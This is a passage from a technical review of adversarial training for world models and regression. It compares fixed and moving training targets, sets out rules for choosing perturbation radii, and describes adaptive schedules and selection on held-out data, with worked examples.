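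For a latent world model, whether the correct prediction changes depends on which input is perturbed. An error in a state the model predicted does not move the real system, so keeping the recorded next state as the training target teaches the model to correct such errors. A changed action can change the real next state, because the robot would execute it. Adversarial World Modeling keeps the recorded next state as the target in both cases.

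### A penalty on *w* or on *w* − *w*ₜ

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack on a classifier. An attack succeeds if the prediction at the perturbed input differs from the model's original prediction under the first definition, from the correct answer for the original input under the second, and from the correct answer for the perturbed input under the third. Only the third guarantees that the attacked prediction is wrong. All three agree if the model was right on the original input and the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged.

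Sun (2025) makes the same distinction for regression in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*. A neural operator is a network that approximates the numerical solver of a physical equation, and the solver can compute the correct output for any perturbed input. A network that reproduces the solver exactly has zero error on perturbed inputs only if the target is recomputed for each one.

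For a linear relation, the outcome at the recorded input is *y* = *w*ₜᵀ*x* + *e*, with true weights *w*ₜ and noise *e*. If the input really changes by δ and the noise stays the same, the outcome becomes *y* + *w*ₜᵀδ. The prediction changes by *w*ᵀδ, so the residual *r* becomes *r* + (*w* − *w*ₜ)ᵀδ, and the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big( r + (w-w_t)^\top \delta \big)^2 = \big( |r| + \epsilon \|w-w_t\|_* \big)^2 .$$

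| Reference for the perturbed prediction | Largest difference | Largest difference at the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original prediction | ε‖*w*‖∗ | ε‖*w*ₜ‖∗ |
| Recorded outcome (fixed target) | \|*r*\| + ε‖*w*‖∗ | \|*e*\| + ε‖*w*ₜ‖∗ |
| True outcome at the perturbed input (moving target) | \|*r*\| + ε‖*w* − *w*ₜ‖∗ | \|*e*\| |

With a fixed target, adversarial training penalises the dual norm of *w* and shrinks the weights towards zero. If the target moves with the input, the penalty is instead on the distance from the true weights, so at *w* = *w*ₜ both the clean and adversarial errors equal the noise variance. No model has a clean error below the noise variance, and the adversarial error is never below the clean error, so the true weights minimise both and there is no trade-off in the population. In the one-variable example with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, a fixed target gave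 a best weight of 0.73 and a clean error of 0.323. With a moving target, the best weight is 1 and both errors are 0.250.

The two objectives are close when the correct answer changes little within the radius. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, proved this for classifiers whose error is a distance between predicted and true probabilities. Let *C* be the largest change in the correct answer within the radius, averaged over the data. The adversarial errors *R* then satisfy

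$$| R_{\text{fixed}} - C | \;\le\; R_{\text{moving}} \;\le\; R_{\text{fixed}} + C .$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so the result also holds for the absolute error in regression. For a linear relation, *C* is ε‖*w*ₜ‖∗.

The lower bound implies that once the fixed-target error falls below *C*, reducing it further raises the minimum possible error against the true answers. Pang and colleagues observed this in a one-dimensional problem with two classes, where *C* was about 0.12. After about 100 training steps, the fixed-target error fell below that value and the moving-target error began to rise.

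If the correct answer does not change within the radius, *C* is zero. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that in that case, with unlimited data, ordinary and adversarial training produce the same model.

### An action changed by 0.08 standard deviations

Suppose a cart's next position is its position plus the action. One record has a position of 2.0, an action of 0.5 and a next position of 2.5, and the actions in the data have a standard deviation of 0.5. Raising the action by 0.08 standard deviations makes it 0.54 and the true next position 2.54, but the fixed target is still 2.5.

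The target is off by 0.04, which is 8% of the standard deviation of the cart's movement, so the squared error is 0.64% of the variance. By comparison, the faulty position labels that Tian and colleagues corrected on Wall were off by half the distance moved.

The effect on the trained model is also small. Without noise, the true weight stays optimal, because 0.08 is far below the threshold of 0.8 for one input. With noise half as large as the variation in movement, the one-variable formula gives a best weight of 0.97 and a clean error about 0.5% above the minimum. A planner using this model to move the cart one metre would choose actions that move it 1.035 metres, but it could correct the excess when it replans.

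The mislabelling is larger if the model takes five actions at once, as DINO-WM does on most tasks. The adversary can change all five in the same direction, which shifts the final position by 0.4 standard deviations of a single action. If the actions vary independently, the standard deviation of the total movement is only √5 ≈ 2.24 times that of one action, so the target is off by 18% of the total's standard deviation. With the same relative noise, the best weight falls to about 0.92.

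These calculations apply only roughly to the PointMaze and Wall models of Agrawal and colleagues, because their adversary does not perturb the action itself and their value of 0.08 may not be a scaling factor.

### The case for keeping the recorded outcome

The main justification for holding the target fixed is that the perturbations are small. Peng and Yang, who also hold it fixed, give a critical radius below which the mislabelling adds no more error than the limited amount of data does. But that radius shrinks as the dataset grows, so a perturbation that was harmless with a thousand records may be the main source of error with a million.

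A planner may also gain more from smoother gradients than it loses from the bias. Agrawal and colleagues found that Adversarial World Modeling reduced the gap between the real and predicted distance to the goal for gradient-based plans, measured as how far the real distance exceeded the predicted one. If the fixed target had mainly made the predictions worse, this gap would probably have grown.

This is evidence for training with an adversary, but it does not favour a fixed target over a moving one. In the earlier example of a model with a ripple, removing the ripple lowers the worst error at a recorded push from 0.039 to 0.020 with a fixed target, and from 0.019 to 0 with a moving one. Both targets penalise the ripple by the same amount, but the fixed target also penalises the correct slope.

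Using a target that changes with the perturbed input is difficult in practice because the true outcome is often unknown. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects such a target because perturbed inputs usually have no labels. In a latent world model, many perturbed vectors have no true next state.

### Where corrected targets can come from

A corrected target can be approximate. If another source predicts that the outcome will change by *v*ᵀδ, adding this to the recorded outcome gives the target *y* + *v*ᵀδ. This target is wrong by at most ε‖*v* − *w*ₜ‖∗, and the penalty becomes ε‖*w* − *v*‖∗. A fixed target corresponds to *v* = 0 and a perfect simulator to *v* = *w*ₜ. In the cart example, a physical model that estimates the effect of the action as 0.9, when the true effect is 1, reduces the error in the target from 0.04 to 0.004.

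In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) trained neural operators on Burgers' equation, a simple model of one-dimensional fluid flow. The network takes a velocity curve sampled at 64 points and predicts the curve one time unit later. The attack adds a smooth bump to the input curve, choosing the bump's position and height by a search that needs no gradients. A simulator computes the correct output for every bumped curve, both in training and when measuring the error under attack. Each method could use 600 simulator runs.

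| Training data | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curves only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% of curves with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth curves and bumps where attacks succeeded | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| The same, with a layer that filters the input | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Training on successful attacks lowered both errors, which is possible when the target changes with the perturbed input. The experiment does not show that the changing target caused the improvement, because Roy and colleagues did not train a model on the same attacks with fixed targets. The models in the last two rows also trained for much longer. After the initial training, they went through about 28 rounds of 100 passes over a growing dataset, while the other models had 200 passes in total. All results come from single runs, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

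Sun's method also uses the solver to find the perturbations. In the linear case, a gradient attack on a fixed target moves the input along *w*, while an attack on a moving target should move it along *w* − *w*ₜ, the direction in which the model and reality respond differently. An attack that recomputes the solver's output at every step but leaves out its slopes still moves along *w*, so it can waste the radius on changes that the model already predicts correctly. In Sun's experiments, attacks that also used the solver's slopes were generally stronger and made training more effective. On one fluid-flow input, such an attack raised the loss from 34.8 to 263.9.

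For a latent world model, the adversary could perturb the original action, execute it in the simulator and encode the resulting image. Every perturbed action would then have a true next state, but each would require a simulator run. Online World Modeling also uses a simulator and has weaker planning results, but it changes which inputs the model trains on as well, so those results are not evidence against updating the target to match the perturbed input.

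If the governing equations are known but solving them is too slow, training can penalise predictions that violate them. Sun points out that a prediction can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from the solver's solution. Checking the equations may also require rates of change over time, which a model that predicts only the final state does not provide. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material, training with this penalty worked much less well than training on targets from the solver. For a vehicle or a cart, the simple equations of motion can supply the slopes *v* directly.

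*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats the labels that perturbed images inherit from the original images as label noise. It proves a lower bound on the share of wrong labels that grows with the perturbation radius as long as the radius is small. Replacing the inherited labels with a mixture of those labels and the predictions of a second, adversarially trained classifier reduced overfitting.

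In dynamics learning, querying a second model takes little compute, but that model may have the same faults as the first. If both have the ripple in the example above, the corrected targets will contain it, and training will no longer penalise it. Averaging several separately trained models could help, as long as their errors differ.

### Why clean accuracy can fall even with correct targets

Roy and colleagues found that adding random bumps raised the clean error, even though the solver had computed every target. This may be chance, because they used single runs. But Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that correct extra data can increase the clean error of a linear model when there are too few records to determine all the weights.

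Their example has three inputs and one training record, *x* = (0, 0, 1). The first two true weights are 1 and 0. The record determines only the third weight, so the minimum-norm interpolator sets the other two to zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct, noise-free outcome of 1 forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the choice with the smallest Euclidean norm is 0.5 for each. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

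If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the clean error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Raghunathan and colleagues give a general formula that compares the gain along the directions that the extra data determine with the harm along the others. The clean error cannot rise if all inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the records together determine every weight. They also found that adversarial training on CIFAR10 reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew.

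Unlabelled data can prevent the harm because they show how much each input varies. Robust self-training first fits an ordinary model and uses it to label the unlabelled inputs. It then adversarially trains a second model on all the data. In the linear case, the second model satisfies every constraint from the correct data and otherwise keeps its predictions as close as possible to those of the first. In the example, this gives weights of 0.91 and 0.09 and a clean error of 0.09, which is lower than that of either of the other two models.

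Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this procedure never raises a linear model's clean error and makes the model's adversarial error equal to its clean error. The theorem assumes that perturbations leave the correct answer unchanged. However, the argument about clean error requires only that the true weights satisfy all the constraints, so it also applies when the correct answer changes with the input, provided the new answer is known exactly.

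On CIFAR10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so the unlabelled data recovered a little over half of the lost clean accuracy. For a dynamics model, an unlabelled input is a state and an action without a recorded next state. Pairing recorded states with other plausible actions would produce many such inputs without running the robot, although the first model may label unfamiliar combinations poorly.

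## How the perturbation size is chosen

When the correct output changes with the input, keeping the target fixed while perturbing the input introduces an error that grows with the perturbation radius. But a radius that is too small leaves the model almost unchanged. The studies in the previous sections used five kinds of rule to set the radius.

| Rule | Information it needs | Purpose it fits |
|---|---|---|
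| Multiple of a standard deviation | Training data and a scaling factor | Inputs without a physical scale, such as the features in a latent world model |
| Theoretical rate, *M*√((log *p*)/*n*) | Numbers of records and inputs, largest input value, and a constant | Low clean error in linear regression |
| Share of signal energy | Average energy of the noise-free signal, and a share | Comparing robustness between images of different size and brightness |
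| Physical units | A sensor's tolerance or an attacker's reach, such as the spare width of a lane | Protection against a known disturbance |
| Detector's alarm threshold | A working detector, genuine data and a tolerable false-alarm rate | Attackers who have to stay undetected |

Physical limits and alarm thresholds describe the disturbance. Setting the radius as a multiple of the standard deviation or a share of the signal energy only makes radii comparable between datasets, so the user still has to choose the multiple or the share.

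### How fast a theoretical radius should shrink

The theoretical radius of Ribeiro and colleagues shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, studied other rates for a fixed number of inputs by setting the maximum-norm radius to η/*n*^γ, where η is a constant. If γ is above 1/2, the perturbation's effect vanishes as data accumulate, and the weights behave like those of ordinary regression. If γ is below 1/2, the bias from the perturbation is larger than the sampling noise. The theory gives irrelevant weights a positive limiting probability of being exactly zero only when γ = 1/2.

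The simulation had ten inputs, three of which mattered, and η was 1. The table gives the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights.

| γ | Radius, 100 records | Error, 100 records | Radius, 1,000 records | Error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.215 | 0.567 | 0.100 | 0.242 |
| 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.241 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.030 |

Xie and Huo call γ = 1/2 the best choice in general, but in their experiment γ = 1 gave a smaller error at every sample size. The noise was low, so a larger radius had little noise to remove. The theory also doesn't specify η, and a smaller η might have changed which γ did better.

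They also propose a two-step method with a separate radius for each input. An ordinary regression first estimates the weights *ŵ*ⱼ, and adversarial training then uses a radius of δ/|*ŵ*ⱼ| for input *j*. With δ = 0.01, an input with a first weight of 0.8 has a radius of 0.0125, and one with a first weight of 0.01 has a radius of 1. The large radius pushes irrelevant weights to zero, and the small one leaves relevant weights almost unbiased. With 1,000 records the error was 0.025, slightly below the best value in the table. These radii help to select inputs, but they aren't based on the likely error in each input.

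### One radius per coordinate or per block

The perturbation radius can be set from each coordinate's standard deviation or from the average standard deviation over a block of coordinates. Agrawal and colleagues keep visual features, body position and actions in separate blocks, but coordinates within a block can also differ in scale. Suppose a block contains a cart's position and velocity, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.1. With a scaling factor of 0.2, separate radii would be 0.34 for position and 0.02 for velocity. The average standard deviation is 0.9, so a shared radius would be 0.18, which is 1.8 times the velocity's standard deviation.

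*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes a measure that reveals this problem. It divides each change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results. In the cart example, the velocity contributes 1.8 to the sum and the position only 0.11.

### Spread along a trajectory or over the dataset

Suppose a point moves one unit per step through the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 2.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 17.5, so the standard deviation is √(17.5/6) = 1.71. A scaling factor of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.34, about a third of a step. The five actions are all 1, so their standard deviation is zero, and so is their radius. In a batch of such trajectories, the adversary can't change the actions, although a planner will try other actions.

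Using the standard deviation over the whole dataset can solve this. If half of the trajectories move right with action 1 and half move left with action −1, the standard deviation is 1, so the factor of 0.2 allows an action error of 0.2.

For positions, however, the dataset's spread can be far too large, because it includes the distances between trajectories.

The spread along a trajectory also depends on how many steps it covers. For 26 positions from 0 to 25, the standard deviation is 7.5, and the same factor allows an error of 1.5 steps instead of a third of a step. Changing the length of the training windows therefore changes the strength of the attack. Setting the perturbation size to a multiple of the typical one-step change would avoid this, since that change is 1 in all of these examples. Agrawal and colleagues did not test such a rule.

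When windows are short, the standard deviation also depends noticeably on the software library. Some libraries divide by one less than the number of values, which gives 1.87 instead of 1.71 for the six positions. For two positions one unit apart, this formula gives 0.71 instead of 0.5, and for a single action it is undefined.

### Outliers, nearly constant inputs and units

A single faulty value can inflate a standard deviation. Suppose 99 sensor readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a hundredth reading is wrongly recorded as 100. The standard deviation of all 100 readings is about 10, so a perturbation radius set to 0.2 standard deviations becomes 2 instead of 0.2. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, would barely change.

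Averaging over trajectories weakens this effect. If one of 16 trajectories has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1, the average is 1.56 and the median is 1.

When each coordinate has its own radius, the radius for a nearly constant input can be too small. Suppose a robot's gripper is open (1) in one record out of a thousand and closed (0) in all others. The standard deviation is 0.032 and the radius is 0.006, so a sensor error of 0.05 is eight times the radius used in training. A lower limit on the radius, based on the sensor's known precision, prevents this. When a whole block of inputs shares one radius, a nearly constant input can instead receive perturbations far outside its recorded range.

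Scaling the radius by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes it depend on the unit of measurement. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the perturbation bound by the variance of each input series. If electricity use has a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts, the variance is 100, and a factor of 0.1 gives a radius of 10 kilowatts. In megawatts, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the variance 0.0001, so the radius is 0.00001 megawatts, or 0.01 kilowatts, which is a thousand times smaller. With the standard deviation, the radius would be 1 kilowatt in either unit. The two rules agree only for a series with a standard deviation of 1.

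### The effect of dimension

A maximum-norm radius *r* lets a vector with *d* coordinates move a Euclidean distance of up to *r*√*d*, so equal scaling factors do not give equally severe perturbations under the maximum and Euclidean norms.

Multiplying the Euclidean radius by √*d* gives the two attacks the same effect on a linear model whose weights are all equal, but not on every linear model. If only one weight is nonzero, the Euclidean attack can use its whole radius on that input and shift the prediction √*d* times as far as the maximum-norm attack.

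Even under the maximum norm, the same scaling factor makes the perturbation more severe in a larger block, as in the example of five actions taken at once. This is because the inputs' natural variations partly cancel, while the adversary moves all inputs in the same direction. With *d* independent inputs of equal weight and standard deviation, a scaling factor λ lets the adversary shift the prediction by λ√*d* times the prediction's standard deviation. For λ = 0.2, the shift is 0.4 standard deviations with 4 inputs, 2 with 100 and 20 with 10,000.

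The attack on a large block of visual features can therefore be stronger than the attack on a small block of actions, even if the actions have a larger factor. The difference is smaller if the features are correlated, because their natural variations then cancel less.

Limiting the number of changed coordinates also limits this growth. In their attacks on forecasting models, Zhang and colleagues allow changes to only a fixed share of the time steps, by default the most recent ones, which they found the most vulnerable. If the attack may change only 25 of 100 steps, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most five times the radius instead of ten.

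### Adapting the size during training

Most work on adaptive perturbation sizes comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to choose actions. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained simulated robots whose executed action was a mixture,

$$(1-\epsilon)\, a + \epsilon\, \bar a ,$$

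of the agent's action *a* and an adversary's action *ā*. The simulator computed the true result of the mixture, so there was no fixed target. In a preliminary test with a constant ε, a value of 0.2 clearly lowered the average return (the total reward) on two of three robots. It also made most of the agents more robust to changes in the robot's mass. A value of 0.01 preserved the return but gave less robustness.

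Liu and colleagues' adaptive method starts at ε = 0.1 and keeps a moving average of the distance between the two actions. In the printed formula, ε rises when the latest distance is below the average and falls when it is above. But at one point they describe the opposite, a weaker attack when the actions are close. On four robots with altered mass and friction, the method did better overall than ordinary training and a constant ε. It also did better than a randomly chosen ε.

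One of their tests raises doubts about whether the adaptation explains the gain. They varied the weight β of past distances in the moving average. At β = 1 the average stays at its starting value of zero, so the formula can only lower ε. The return under attacks on the observations was still 2,566, close to the 2,621 at the best setting, β = 0.5, and both had standard deviations of about 800. If the code follows the formula, an ε that could only decrease worked about as well as one that adapted.

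A single size for the whole task can be too strong in some states and too weak in others. On a narrow bridge, for example, an attack that is harmless elsewhere can make crossing impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses a size for each state. A network estimates the return for 40 candidate sizes, and the method finds the largest one that preserves a share α of the gap between the unperturbed and the worst-case return. If these returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to reach a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 under the attack. Training then draws random sizes, most of them below this limit.

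The main experiment tested attacks on the observations of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation radius were robust mainly at that radius. Training with uniformly random radii gave robustness over a wider range, and the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better than both, with and without an attack. The experiment used only this robot and three training runs per setting.

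Other methods start with a weak adversary and strengthen it. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) steadily raises the radius of a PGD attack on a drone's observations. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the agent's progress set the pace. Their budget ε limits how much the adversary may change the probabilities of the next states, so it isn't an input radius. In simplified notation, the update is

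$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \eta \big[ 2\alpha (\epsilon_{\text{target}} - \epsilon_t) - c_t \big] ,$$

where η is a step size, α now controls the pace, and *c*ₜ is the estimated loss in worst-case return per unit of extra budget. The budget stops rising when the two terms in brackets balance. With α = 1, a target of 0.5 and a constant *c*ₜ of 0.2, it stops at 0.4, so the agent never trains at the full target.

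Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% in return under perturbations that did not occur in training. On a hopping robot with slightly noisy observations, a large fixed budget gave a return of 39, much worse than the 465 from ordinary, non-robust training. A linear schedule gave 157 and the adaptive schedule gave 831. The 95% interval for the adaptive schedule overlaps with the interval for ordinary training but not with the other two.

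*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) adapts how often perturbations occur instead of their size. Performance without perturbations fell more with a linear schedule than with the adaptive one, even though average exposure to perturbations was the same.

These gains may not carry over to dynamics models. An agent that is attacked too strongly may never reach a reward and so has nothing to learn from, whereas a dynamics model has a recorded target for every input, even under a strong attack.

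### Why the training radius can differ from the test radius

In simulations of linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the best training radius was not always the radius of the attack at test time. One reason is that every training radius below the interpolation threshold gives the same exact fit to the training data. If the test radius is below this threshold, only a training radius above it can reduce the overfitting.

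A smaller training radius can be the better compromise between clean and adversarial error. In the earlier example with one input and a noise level of 0.5, suppose the attack at test time has a radius of 0.5. The formula for the adversarial error gives these values:

| Training radius | Clean error | Adversarial error at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.899 |
| 0.2 | 0.258 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.323 | 0.787 |

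Training at 0.2 achieves almost three fifths of the possible reduction in adversarial error, with about a ninth of the increase in clean error.

The best radius also depends on the other settings. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) tunes the training radius together with a ridge penalty to minimise the error of interest. Adversarial training and the penalty both shrink the weights, so a radius that works well without a penalty may be too large with one.

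### Selecting a radius on held-out data

A selection procedure for a dynamics model can combine the clean error, the adversarial error and task success:

1. **Set the requirements.** Choose the test radius from a sensor's tolerance or an attacker's reach, and decide how much extra clean error is acceptable. For a planner, which has no natural radius, use several test radii.
2. **Hold out whole trajectories.** Consecutive records are nearly identical, so a random split of single records would put near copies of the test data into the training set.
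3. **Train the candidates.** Use a coarse grid of scaling factors, such as 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with the same number of updates and several random seeds for each. The factor of zero measures the effect of further training alone.
4. **Compare clean errors.** Drop every candidate above the limit from the first step.
5. **Compare adversarial errors.** Attack all remaining models in the same way, with many PGD steps and several random starts, whatever attack they were trained on. If a simulator is available, also compare predictions for perturbed actions with the true outcomes. A model that ignores its actions can have a low error against fixed targets.
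6. **Test the task.** For pure forecasting, select the model with the lowest adversarial error. For planning, run the remaining models with the intended planner and replanning schedule, and select by success rate. If several do equally well, prefer the smallest radius, which causes the least bias from the fixed target.
7. **Repeat the test on new problems.** Use problems that played no part in the selection.

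This order saves computation because prediction errors are faster to measure than planning success. But Cheung and He found that a low prediction error is a poor guide to planning success, so the limit on clean error should exclude only clearly damaged models.

The last step matters most when the grid is large. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, tried 36 combinations of scaling factors on Wall. If 36 models each had a true success rate of 90% and each was tested on a separate set of 50 problems, the best score would average about 98% by chance. The selected model's expected score on 50 new problems would still be 90%.
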